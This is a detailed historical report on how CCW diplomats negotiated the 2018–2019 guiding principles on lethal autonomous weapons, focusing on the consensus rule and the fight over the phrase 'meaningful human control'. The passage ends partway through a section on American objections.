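# The negotiation of the 2019 Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons

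## The forum, its consensus rule and the disagreement over human control

The Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems are eleven short statements about weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 arms treaty, adopted them by consensus at their annual meeting in Geneva on 13–15 November 2019. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had drafted them. It agreed ten principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*.

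Principle (b) requires states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Under principle (c), the only one added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. The text does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which many states and campaigners had asked for, or even "human control". The nearest wording is "a responsible chain of human command and control" in principle (d), which refers to military hierarchy and does not specify what a person in that chain must be able to do with the weapon.

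### The Convention and its expert group

The main text of the CCW contains general provisions, and five separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. GICHD's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), a Geneva demining centre's edition of the treaty, says the aim is to minimise suffering in armed conflict by prohibiting or regulating weapons that may cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects.

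A state consents to each protocol separately. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), 123 states had joined the Convention by December 2016, but only 91 had joined the protocol on explosive remnants. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. A rule on autonomous weapons could be added to the CCW as a sixth protocol, and a state that disliked it could stay out. But the parties adopt the text of a protocol by consensus, so that state could also block its adoption.

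The parties, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties, take decisions at an annual meeting and at a Review Conference about every five years. They first put autonomous weapons on the agenda in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts. The Review Conference of December 2016 then set up the GGE. A few months earlier, the United States had called a formal group premature and Russia had urged caution, according to *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, a report by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

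The GGE's mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" for dealing with emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the parties kept this broad on purpose because, after three years of talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was and therefore about what might solve it. The group could make recommendations, but to negotiate a treaty it would have needed a new mandate, which also required consensus. Every party could join, and observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and NGOs could attend and speak but had no say in the decision.

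The table below follows the chronology of UNODA, with session dates from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* and from conference documents.

| Date | Meeting | Chair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Annual meeting of the parties | Simon-Michel (France) | Decision to hold an informal meeting of experts |
| May 2014 | First informal meeting of experts | Simon-Michel (France) | Chair's report |
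| April 2015 | Second informal meeting of experts | Biontino (Germany) | Chair's report |
| November 2015 | Annual meeting of the parties | Aryasinha (Sri Lanka) | Third experts' meeting, with leave to recommend further work by consensus |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Third informal meeting of experts | Biontino (Germany) | Agreed recommendations for the Review Conference |
| 12–16 December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | Janjua (Pakistan) | Creation of the GGE |
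| 13–17 November 2017 | GGE | Gill (India) | First consensus report |
| 22–24 November 2017 | Annual meeting of the parties | Rowland (United Kingdom) | Ten days of talks for 2018 |
| 9–13 April and 27–31 August 2018 | GGE | Gill (India) | Ten "possible guiding principles"; four policy options |
| 21–23 November 2018 | Annual meeting of the parties | – | Seven days of talks for 2019 |
| 25–29 March and 20–21 August 2019 | GGE | Gjorgjinski (North Macedonia) | An eleventh principle; recommendation to endorse all eleven |
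| 13–15 November 2019 | Annual meeting of the parties | Hashmi (Pakistan) | Endorsement of the eleven principles |

### How consensus works

Consensus means that the parties adopt a text without a vote. The chair asks whether any state objects and, if none does, declares the text adopted. A single state can therefore block a proposal, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of NGOs, reminded journalists before the August 2018 session.

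The parties to the Convention practised consensus before it became a written requirement. According to a United Nations conference document, the committee that prepared the Second Review Conference in 2001 asked its president to affirm that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never decided anything by vote. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) does not mention consensus and only refers decisions to Article 8 of the Convention. The GGE's mandate, which opens the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), explicitly requires the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

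The decision on meeting days for 2019 is an example. In August 2018 the GGE recommended ten days of talks. At the annual meeting that November, Russia alone pressed for fewer and the parties settled on seven, according to *Handful of Countries Including the US and Russia Hamper Discussions to Ban* (2018), an article by the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that favours a ban. The chair for 2019 made up the difference with three days of informal sessions. These had no interpretation, and France complained that delegations could not take part on equal terms, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write.

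The consensus rule also affects other subjects under the CCW. In November 2019, most of the delegations that spoke on incendiary weapons condemned their use or expressed concern about it, but the open opposition of two states kept the subject off the next year's agenda. Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, calls the practice "consensus-as-unanimity". States can also object to a meeting's rules of procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that the 2024 annual meeting was held informally because Russia would confirm those rules only with limits on observers.

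The consensus rule also affects where a statement appears in a GGE report. Every state must agree to the body of the report, but the chair can issue a summary without that agreement, on his or her own responsibility. In the summary annexed to the 2018 report, the chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, wrote that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept" for the talks. The ten principles in the body of that report contain no such statement.

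The consensus rule favours states content with existing law, which need only withhold their agreement, while a state that wants a new rule must persuade every other party. Kayser and Beck (2019), in *Convergence?*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argue that this lets a few governments weaken texts and slow the work. The British delegation argued that a treaty would not win over the states best able to build these weapons and so "would have no practical effect". Kayser and Beck reply that earlier weapons treaties influenced the conduct of powers that never joined them.

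There was a precedent for leaving the forum, since states that wanted to ban cluster munitions had negotiated their 2008 convention in a separate process. But Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin point out that such a process needs a government to lead and finance it, and at the end of 2019 no obvious candidate had come forward. For the time being, the supporters of human control had to work in a forum where its opponents had a veto. The supporters had a veto too, but using it would have blocked the principles without securing stronger wording.

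### Autonomous weapons, humanitarian law and control

In 2019 the CCW still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Roughly, they are weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Diplomats call selecting and engaging targets the "critical functions". Some delegations thought a working definition was essential, while others did not want to delay the talks for one.

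States also disagreed about whether such weapons existed yet. In 2018 the GGE heard about an anti-tank artillery system that had been in service for fifteen years. Its crew chooses only the target area. The warhead releases two munitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, fires if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can recall the munitions after release. This system meets the rough definition above. In 2019 India proposed a narrower test, the ability to learn or to redefine a mission independently, which the system would presumably fail. Costa Rica and Peru found the narrower approach too restrictive, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin.

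International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires fighters to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an operation to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, which this report calls a weapons review.

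The sides in the GGE disagreed over whether existing IHL is clear enough about how much of the work a person must do, though none disputed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Austria told the group in March 2019 that judging proportionality requires distinctively human judgement. If so, some weapons fail to comply with IHL however well they perform. Estonia answered that no single rule of IHL requires human control, which is only a practical means of keeping the use of force lawful. If that is right, the amount of control can vary with the weapon and the setting, and a general standard adds little to the law.

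Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that people must keep substantive control over weapons and the use of force. A soldier who approves each target a computer offers, without the time or information to question it, has control in name only. The British NGO Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in a 2013 commentary on UK government policy. States took it up at the first CCW meeting of experts in May 2014.

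Those who used the phrase meant different things by it. Kayser and Beck quote Luxembourg as wanting control at every stage of a weapon's life, above all when it selects a target and applies force. The Netherlands based its view on current targeting practice, in which no single operator controls the whole cycle. Planners choose the objective, others select the weapon and estimate the damage, and their combined decisions may amount to sufficient control even if the weapon picks the final target. A rule based on Luxembourg's reading could forbid weapons that the Dutch reading would allow.

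Many delegations shortened "meaningful human control" to "human control". The United States preferred "human judgement", which concerns a person's decision to use force and does not imply that the person continues to control the weapon afterwards.

### Four policy options

Paragraph 28 of the 2018 report lists four possible responses to autonomous weapons without naming the states that supported them. The delegations' statements and the records of NGOs and researchers identify most of these states.

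A legally binding instrument had the most vocal support. Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a mandate "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". Colombia, Iraq, Pakistan, Panama, a group of African states and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted an outright ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty*. A ban would forbid a class of weapon, while the three-state proposal would create a duty to keep control. The Campaign counted a majority of the 88 participating states in favour of treaty talks. *Support Grows for Killer Robots Ban* (2018), by Human Rights Watch, a member of the Campaign, more cautiously describes "many countries" as supporting a ban. The chair's summary in the GGE's report reproduces the three-state proposal in full, but paragraph 28, which every state had to accept,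 omits "meaningful" and refers only to "human control".

France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017. It would not be legally binding, but would affirm that humans make the final decisions on the use of force and maintain control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and a body to monitor the technology could come later. By March 2019 Bulgaria, Finland, Luxembourg, Ireland and Switzerland backed the idea, Kayser and Beck found, and Belgium was willing to accept a declaration, a treaty or both. These states disagreed on where a declaration should lead. France considered treaty negotiations "premature and counterproductive", whereas Luxembourg saw a declaration as a foundation for a possible treaty.

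Another group of states wanted to work out how existing law applies, mainly by improving weapons reviews and sharing experience of them. Argentina submitted papers on reviews in both years, and Australia described its own procedure. The Netherlands thought the law adequate but suggested an interpretive guide. In 2019 Portugal proposed a survey of the applicable rules, modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document, which surveys the rules for private military companies. Estonia and the Netherlands showed interest. Austria welcomed better reviews but doubted that they could be enough. Each state conducts its own reviews by its own criteria, so two states may reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

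The last option was to take no further legal measures, on the ground that IHL already fully covers these weapons. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States held this view in August 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that they opposed a treaty, a political declaration and any other new measure, and wanted the group to explore the weapons' possible benefits instead.

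These camps overlapped. Australia appears in two of them. The United Kingdom rejected a treaty and considered existing law sufficient, but still saw merit in the Franco-German declaration. The GGE noted that the options were not necessarily mutually exclusive.

Some states that resisted a treaty still supported the term "human control". The Netherlands opposed a new binding instrument but insisted on meaningful human control, arguing that weapons beyond such control are already illegal. Britain also spoke freely of human control while opposing a treaty. In August 2018, Human Rights Watch saw "strong convergence" on the need to retain some form of human control. Fewer states openly opposed the term than opposed a treaty. The foremost critics, Australia and the United States, argued that "control" has no single meaning. Under the consensus rule, however, one determined objector was enough to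 keep the term out.

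## How ten principles were agreed in 2018

In 2018 Ambassador Gill, the chair of the GGE, had ten days of meetings, split between April and August, to produce a report that no party would block. He collected the points on which delegations already seemed to agree, under the heading "emerging commonalities", instead of first trying to settle the dispute over human control. He put most of what they disputed into his chair's summary, outside the agreed text. The group agreed on the ten "Possible Guiding Principles" at the end of the August session, after one in the morning on Saturday 1 September.

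### What the 2017 session had settled

Several of the principles go back to the GGE's first report, of November 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the group had concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any future LAWS, that states remain responsible for deploying new weapons in armed conflict, and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research on the same technologies. UNODA (2018) presented these conclusions as guidance for the coming year.

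Agreement on IHL had taken some persuasion. Gill (2020), in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, recalls that the Chinese delegate raised concerns in 2017 about the reference to IHL. The reply was that the CCW deals with armed conflict and lethal weapons, so IHL was plainly relevant whether or not states wanted new rules. A separate UN expert group on cyber security had broken down that year, chiefly over whether international law applies to cyber conflict. Gill thinks the 2018 principles would have been impossible without the earlier sentence on IHL.

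Principle (b) also has a forerunner in the 2017 report, a conclusion about the responsibility of states. The group changed the subject to human responsibility and added a reason, that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Professor Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur had made the same point to the group in April 2018, when he argued that nobody can hold a machine accountable or punish it.

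### The sunrise slide

Delegations discussed the human element on 11 and 12 April. Gill had circulated a compilation of their earlier views, and he then showed three slides, which he described in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). The first, known as the "sunrise slide", listed the "touch points" at which people deal with a weapon during its life cycle. In April there were four: research and development; testing and evaluation; deployment, command and control; and use, including the ability to abort.

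Some delegations wanted an earlier stage for national policy and procurement, and a later one for assessing how the weapon had performed, so the United Nations report of the session lists six stages, numbered from zero ("political direction in the pre-development phase") to five ("post-use assessment"). By August the idea had spread, and the United Kingdom called its working paper for that month's session "Human Machine Touchpoints".

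The slide shifted the question for delegations from whether a person must control a weapon at the moment of attack to what people should do at each stage of a weapon's life. The group was split on the first question, which is close to yes-or-no, but every delegation could answer the second from its own practice. A state that relied on testing and training could contribute as much as one that wanted an operator to approve each target.

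The weakness of the approach is that people can be closely involved in designing, testing and deploying a weapon that then selects targets without human involvement. Some delegations replied that spreading human control over several stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every stage. Many wanted the group to work out how much and what kind of control each stage required. In 2018 the group agreed only that it would be "useful to continue discussions" on the extent and quality of human-machine interaction.

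The slide could also seem to exclude research and testing from international regulation, as Gill later acknowledged. A solid line on it indicated that national rules could cover every stage, while international or industry rules might cover only some. Gill answered that the boundaries between industry standards, national rules and international norms were "sliding doors", and gave the weapons review as an example of an international duty that states already carry out at home.

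Gill handled the missing definition in much the same way. Delegations stacked up attributes that LAWS might have without choosing among them, which he calls a "LEGO exercise". He feared that defining LAWS while the technology was still developing would overlook routes to such weapons. Definitions in arms control can also contain exemptions that suit particular countries, and he thought some delegates remembered the CCW's failed talks on cluster munitions in 2011.

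### A table of 192 phrases

Gill's second slide listed the terms that delegations were using for the human role. The list reappears in the final report as paragraph 22 of Annex III, the chair's summary. Every entry except the word "human" is in brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that is not yet agreed.

| Part of the phrase | Entries, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|
| Verb (4) | ensuring, exerting, maintaining, preserving |
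| Qualifier (6) | appropriate, meaningful, minimum indispensable extent of, minimum level of, substantive, sufficient |
| Fixed word | human |
| Noun (8) | control, decision, involvement, judgement, participation, responsibility, supervision, validation |

Each phrase combines one entry from each row, so four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns give 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 possible phrases. They include "ensuring meaningful human control", which the campaigners wanted, and "maintaining appropriate human judgement", which is close to the American position. Leaving out the qualifier gives 32 more, such as "ensuring human control".

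The layout makes the nouns look interchangeable, but they mean different things. A person who supervises a weapon watches it work, and a person who validates a target approves a choice the machine has made. A commander may bear responsibility without having done either. Gill combined three of the nouns as "control/supervision/judgment" in his questions to the April expert panel, and he wrote in his summary that delegations had reaffirmed the importance of "human control, supervision, oversight or judgement in the use of force". The "or" meant that a delegation could agree with the sentence even if it liked only one of the nouns.

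The table in the final report is identical to the one in the April summary. For principle (b), the group took "responsibility" from the table's nouns, used no qualifier, and chose a verb, "retained", that was not in the table. The principles do not use "meaningful", and they use "control" only as part of "command and control". Every delegation had had the table with both words since April, so the absence of "meaningful human control" cannot have been an oversight.

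### The summary and the agreed text

Gill calls the chair's summary "a practical device" for recording different views on the outcome without blocking progress on substance. He had used one in 2017, and in 2018 he wrote another after the April meeting and then expanded it to cover the August meeting. The changes between the two 2018 versions mostly favour supporters of human control.

The final version includes two statements that were not in the April discussion of how to characterise LAWS. One is that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept". The other is that many delegations thought human control, particularly over the critical functions, was necessary for compliance with IHL, while some "underlined difficulties" with the notion. In April Gill recorded a view that terms such as human control "did not create an obligation under IHL". In the final version, this became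 "were not expressly foreseen by IHL", a smaller concession to the sceptics.

The later version also changed who applies the law. The April summary required a weapon to possess "the capability of distinction and proportionality", as though the machine made those judgements. The later version required only that the weapon could be used in accordance with the rules, which leaves people to apply them.

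In the part of the report that needed consensus, the phrase "human control" occurs only twice, both times in descriptions of what some states had proposed. Yet nearly every delegation affirmed in August that humans should always retain ultimate control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

The summary and the principles do not strictly contradict each other. Gill wrote that delegations saw human control as a core concept "for advancing discussions", and a state can think human control is the right subject for talks but still reject it as a rule. The word "generally" also allows that some delegations disagreed. Quoting the sentence as the GGE's agreed position therefore overstates its status, because the dissenters never had to accept it.

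The agreed text comes closest to requiring human control in paragraph 23, on the human element. Humans must retain responsibility for the use of force, and this "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon". But it need do so only "to the extent possible or feasible" and only if intervention is necessary to comply with IHL. Even with these qualifications, the ability to intervene did not become a principle. The group "affirmed" the principles but only "noted" the points about the human element.

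### The August drafts

The United Nations timetable *GGE on LAWS* (2018) lists three hours of regional consultations on 17 August, ten days before the second session. The session opened with another expert panel and returned to the agenda items from April. Acheson's *New law needed now* (2018) reports that on 29 August the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group, Austria, Brazil and Mexico pressed for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the United States and Russia said they would reject one.

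Gill's first draft of the conclusions has the same date. Two more drafts followed on 30 and 31 August, and then a text dated 1 September. Reaching Critical Will lists all four in *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Comparing observers' reports on the debates with the adopted report shows what happened to several disputed passages.

Delegations spent Thursday on the draft, and some proposed so many changes that they practically rewrote it. Acheson (2018), in *Effectuating our intention*, complains that Gill introduced three terms "at the eleventh hour": "human agency", "intelligent autonomous systems" and a "technology lighthouse mechanism". No delegation understood the last term, and all three prolonged the talks while people tried to work out what they meant.

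The complaint is only partly fair. "Intelligent autonomous systems" appeared in the 2017 conclusions, and Gill's April summary used the same words in a different order. His final summary kept the term, and principle (j) has the similar "intelligent autonomous technologies". "Human agency" did depart from the language of the talks, and it was dropped entirely. The description of the Franco-German declaration now refers to a "technology review" instead of a lighthouse, though a "lighthouse function" remains in the annex.

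Delegations also argued over which expertise to recognise. A few wanted only military and technical expertise, but Austria and others insisted on legal and ethical knowledge as well. The adopted report acknowledges contributions from academia and civil society, and recommends independent ethics reviews during research and development "where feasible and appropriate".

Another proposal was to merge the document's sections on characterisation and on the human element, because so many states characterised LAWS by the degree of human control. The group rejected this, according to *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (Surber, 2018), an account by an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation, an NGO that attended the session. Keeping the sections separate let the group describe the weapons without taking a position on how much control people should have over them.

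The recommendation on future work also became weaker. On Thursday night, Acheson expected a slightly stronger mandate focused on specific outcomes, with a treaty, a declaration and better weapons reviews listed in an annex as options. Germany had proposed that the group focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". The adopted recommendation keeps the existing mandate, and Germany's wording appears only in the chair's summary.

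### The last night

According to Surber, Friday's meeting ran eight hours over and ended at 1.10 a.m. Acheson (2018) writes in *Mind the downward spiral* that few delegations had expected to negotiate principles, which were "not a pre-agreed outcome". Acheson describes confusion during the day as states realised that Gill wanted them to accept text that others might later use to limit the talks.

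The adopted text contains several safeguards against that kind of use. The heading is "Possible Guiding Principles", and "Possible" stayed in it until 2019. The group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". They appear in the summary as an "early harvest", a term from trade negotiations for agreeing the easy points before the rest is ready. Delegations also noted that the principles could be updated.

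The sharpest dispute reported from that night was about human rights law. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, relays a report that the United States and Russia both objected to text under which international human rights law would guide the group's further work. According to Acheson, they made the broader argument that this law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. Acheson calls this an "appalling" retreat from 2016, when there had been widespread agreement that the law did apply. Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to both ethics and human rights.

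UNA-UK took its information from the director of Reaching Critical Will, the group for which Acheson was writing, so the two accounts are not independent. But the adopted wording is consistent with both. The introduction to the principles names the UN Charter, IHL and "relevant ethical perspectives" as guides for future work. Austria and Costa Rica thus got a reference to ethics but not to human rights. The report mentions human rights law only once, in the summary of a talk by an engineering professor, who observed that IHL sets a higher threshold. The introduction does refer to "international law" in general, so a state can still argue that human rights law is included.

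This happened in the Human Rights Council's chamber. The talks had moved there on the Tuesday, and advocates of a ban had hoped the setting would encourage delegations to consider human rights.

The other long argument concerned the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. Gill's draft had suggested they might help armed forces comply with international law. Australia asked him to say more about this, while other governments wanted every such reference deleted. On the final night, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico still refused to accept principles that mentioned benefits.

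On the Monday, the group had heard a speaker argue each side's case. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy said that if autonomy could improve compliance with IHL, using it would be more ethical than not using it. Knut Dörmann, the chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued that when a machine can start an attack by itself, nobody can be sure where, when or how it will attack. He saw a significant risk that it would breach the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

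The compromise is principle (h), under which "consideration should be given" to using these technologies "in upholding compliance with IHL". It drops the word "benefits" but keeps the idea as something to consider. Gill similarly softened his summary. In April he wrote that an underwater vessel that would check sonar readings against a register of ships before firing a torpedo "would lead to greater compliance with IHL", but in the final version he changed "would lead" to "could lead".

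### Where the principles came from

The table lists the ten principles with their letters in 2018 and in 2019, when a new (c) moved most of them down one place. The last column shows the earliest forerunner of each in the records of 2017 and 2018. For (a), (j) and (k), this is an earlier agreement. Most of the other forerunners are similar in subject or argument, which does not prove that one text led to the other.

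| 2018 | 2019 | Subject | Forerunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | (a) | IHL applies fully | GGE conclusion of 2017 |
| (b) | (b) | Human responsibility for decisions on use | 2017 conclusion on state responsibility; Lambert's talk in April 2018 |
| (c) | (d) | Accountability and a human chain of command | April debate on keeping weapons subordinate to commanders |
| (d) | (e) | Weapons reviews | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I; Argentina's paper of April 2018 |
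| (e) | (f) | Security, terrorism and proliferation | Concerns about hacking and misuse raised in both sessions |
| (f) | (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation | Testing stage of the sunrise slide; expert talks on certification |
| (g) | (h) | Use of the technology to uphold IHL | US paper of April 2018 on humanitarian benefits |
| (h) | (i) | No attribution of human qualities to machines | April question whether machines make decisions or merely respond to inputs |
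| (i) | (j) | No obstacle to peaceful uses | GGE conclusion of 2017 |
| (j) | (k) | The CCW as an appropriate framework | GGE conclusion of 2017 |

Principle (h) has the most convincing link to a national paper. The United States submitted "Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" in April and was among the states that pressed the point in August, and (h) covers the same subject. The link between Argentina's paper on weapons reviews and principle (e) is weaker, because (e) closely follows the wording of Article 36 and could have been written without another model.

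Two states that wanted a treaty submitted papers. Venezuela submitted "General Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" in April on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement and others, and Brazil submitted "Areas of Convergence on LAWS" in August. Gill was therefore not alone in looking for principles or common ground. The Movement wanted a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The two papers may have influenced the format of the ten principles, but the principles prohibit nothing and do not call for a treaty.

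### Gill's account and the observers'

Gill writes that the sunrise slide allowed the GGE "to move beyond the conceptual discussion" of meaningful human control and similar terms, and to examine what people do in each phase. This describes April fairly well, but August less well. The slide gave delegations something else to agree on, but they still disagreed about human control. Surber calls the degree of human involvement the "main 'dividing point'" between states that wanted a treaty or declaration and those that wanted to keep talking. Acheson also traces Thursday's disagreements to it, and reports that the United States dismissed meaningful human control as "divisive". In his own summary, Gill still calls for further clarification of both "meaningful human control" and "human judgment".

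Gill found the term attractive because it offered a way to secure compliance with IHL without negotiating additional norms, and he writes that some saw it as problematic for that very reason. Austria, Brazil and Chile, by contrast, wanted a treaty to ensure meaningful human control. If Gill is right, some people resisted the term because they feared it would replace new law, while some governments resisted it because they feared it would lead to new law.

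The observers had their own commitments. Reaching Critical Will belongs to a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and Acheson wrote on 31 August that compromises in the CCW are "always made by those who want progress". By 4 September, after the last night, Acheson's view was more mixed, holding that the five states opposed to new measures had blocked a stronger mandate but had failed to dictate the conclusions. The removal of "benefits" and the inclusion of ethics support this view. Surber, who was less committed to either side, thought the supporters of a ban and those who wanted more discussion were delivering "monologues that do not intersect", which is hard to reconcile with a search for emerging commonalities.

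Gill accepts the criticism that principles may not be enough without a clear link to practice and accountability. But he argues that starting with principles lets a divided group build up agreements without first deciding what kind of instrument will contain them. He would treat the principles as "core norms" and add shared understandings on weapons reviews and human-machine interaction, which each state would implement itself.

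However, his list of the "ten principles agreed in 2018" has only nine. It omits (h), over which six Latin American governments had delayed the talks on the final night.

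## The arguments for and against the words "human control"

By March 2019 most governments in the GGE agreed that people must control the critical functions of weapons, according to Surber's report on that month's session for ICT4Peace (2019). A few militarily important states still did not want the words "human control" in an agreed text. They argued that the term has no agreed meaning, that IHL does not contain it, and that it would condemn lawful weapons already in service. They also argued that what matters is that a weapon carries out its user's intention, and that autonomy may spare civilians.

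The United States made all five arguments in papers from April 2018, August 2018 and March 2019. The other objectors relied on fewer of them and did not all want the same thing.

### The objectors

The United States used a rival phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the August session, explains that "appropriate" varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon, because computers perform some functions better than people. It adds that the directive deliberately permits weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions".

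ICT4Peace reports that Russia called notions of human control subjective and open to politicisation. Russia and Israel both wanted each state to decide its own level of oversight. Russia's March 2019 paper still left people a role. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, it said that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use an autonomous weapon. Because planning comes before launch, this formula would not require anyone to supervise the weapon afterwards.

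Australia had a broader idea of control than most delegations and therefore doubted that the term was useful. Its March 2019 paper describes a "system of control", in which an armed force controls violence through its combined legal, technical and command procedures, rather than depending on one operator's control of the weapon. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) treats this as an attempt to connect general principles to technical practice by supplying a structure in which the principles apply and a measurable legal standard. Australia could presumably have met a requirement of "human control" in this sense without changing its practice, but other delegations would have read the same words more strictly.

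ICT4Peace also lists the United Kingdom, qualified by "arguably", among the states that dismissed the term. This is misleading. Britain's August 2018 paper has "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles" in its title, and the detailed notes in the ICT4Peace report attribute objections to the words themselves only to the United States, Russia and Australia. Britain accepted the term but applied it to the weapon's whole life cycle, so that design, testing and mission planning all count as control. This leaves open whether anyone must be able to act once the weapon is searching for a target.

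British policy also defined the problem narrowly. It applied the term LAWS only to machines that understand "higher-level intent" and can decide on a course of action without human oversight, and Britain undertook not to develop them. The NGO Article 36 objects in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that nobody can yet build such a machine. It argues that the definition places no limits on nearer-term systems in which computers repeatedly choose targets.

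In April 2018, in Geneva, France was one of five states that explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law on lethal autonomous weapons, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded. France's working paper that August had "human-machine interaction" in its title, where the British paper had "human control". In a speech on artificial intelligence in April 2019, the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. France's position seems inconsistent, because one might expect a government that finds the loss of human control unacceptable to support a rule against it.

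The conflict is smaller than it looks. The political declaration that France proposed with Germany did affirm human control, so France resisted a binding rule more than it resisted the words. Parly was also speaking only of machines outside all control, a distinction that French policy later spelled out. France (2021) called for "sufficient human control" over partially autonomous weapons, and France (2024) described fully autonomous ones as operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Hardly any armed force would want the latter. Surber reports that many states told the GGE in August 2018 that they had no interest in fully autonomous weapons because commanders always want to keep some control. France therefore gave up little through Parly's refusal, which left open how much control partially autonomous weapons need.

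### The lack of an agreed meaning

In its August 2018 paper, the United States argued that delegations interpreted "human control" so differently that the term hindered discussion. It added that the means of controlling weapons vary greatly between systems, so a lesson about one may be of little use for another. Australia, Israel and South Korea also cited the lack of a common understanding, either of human control or of LAWS, as a reason to keep talking before adopting any legal or political restraint.

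At a side event in April 2018, Human Rights Watch replied that the delegations agreed on control despite their differing terms (Digital Watch, *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*, 2018). The delegations did share a general aim, but they also had real differences. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, for example, disagreed over whether earlier planning is enough. Eklund's later study, *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes that the concept still lacked the definition a regulation would need, though its key elements were a useful starting point.

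Austria, Brazil and Chile thought states could begin negotiating a treaty before agreeing on what "human control" meant. Their proposed mandate would presumably have left the definition to the negotiation. They also limited the requirement for human control to critical functions, so the variety of steering and guidance systems mattered less than the American paper suggested. Supporters of a treaty wanted every state to follow the same rules, which national policies could not guarantee.

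The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, tried to work out what the term means in practice. In June 2018 it met independent specialists in autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics to draw lessons for weapons from civilian experience. The resulting paper, ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), lists three things a person needs to supervise an autonomous machine: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control to take over or switch the machine off. It also lists four limits that make the consequences of using such a machine more predictable: limits on its task, its environment, how long it operates and over what area. Makers of industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already work to strict standards of this kind. Boulanin (2020), in *Limits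 on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, continued the search for practical elements of control in a project with the ICRC.

The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was no more precise. The United States itself called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level of judgement, so if divergent interpretations rule out "human control", they ought to rule out the American phrase too. The United States could defend its phrase by pointing to the directive's detailed rules on testing, training and senior review. But those rules are national policy, and in the same paper it opposed any international standard for human-machine interaction because new technology might soon make such a standard obsolete, an objection that a better definition of human control would not have met.

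### A term from outside humanitarian law

The second American argument was that earlier weapons treaties were not meant to establish control. According to the August 2018 paper, the CCW and its protocols are meant to secure distinction, proportionality and precautions. Control over a weapon can help achieve these aims but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

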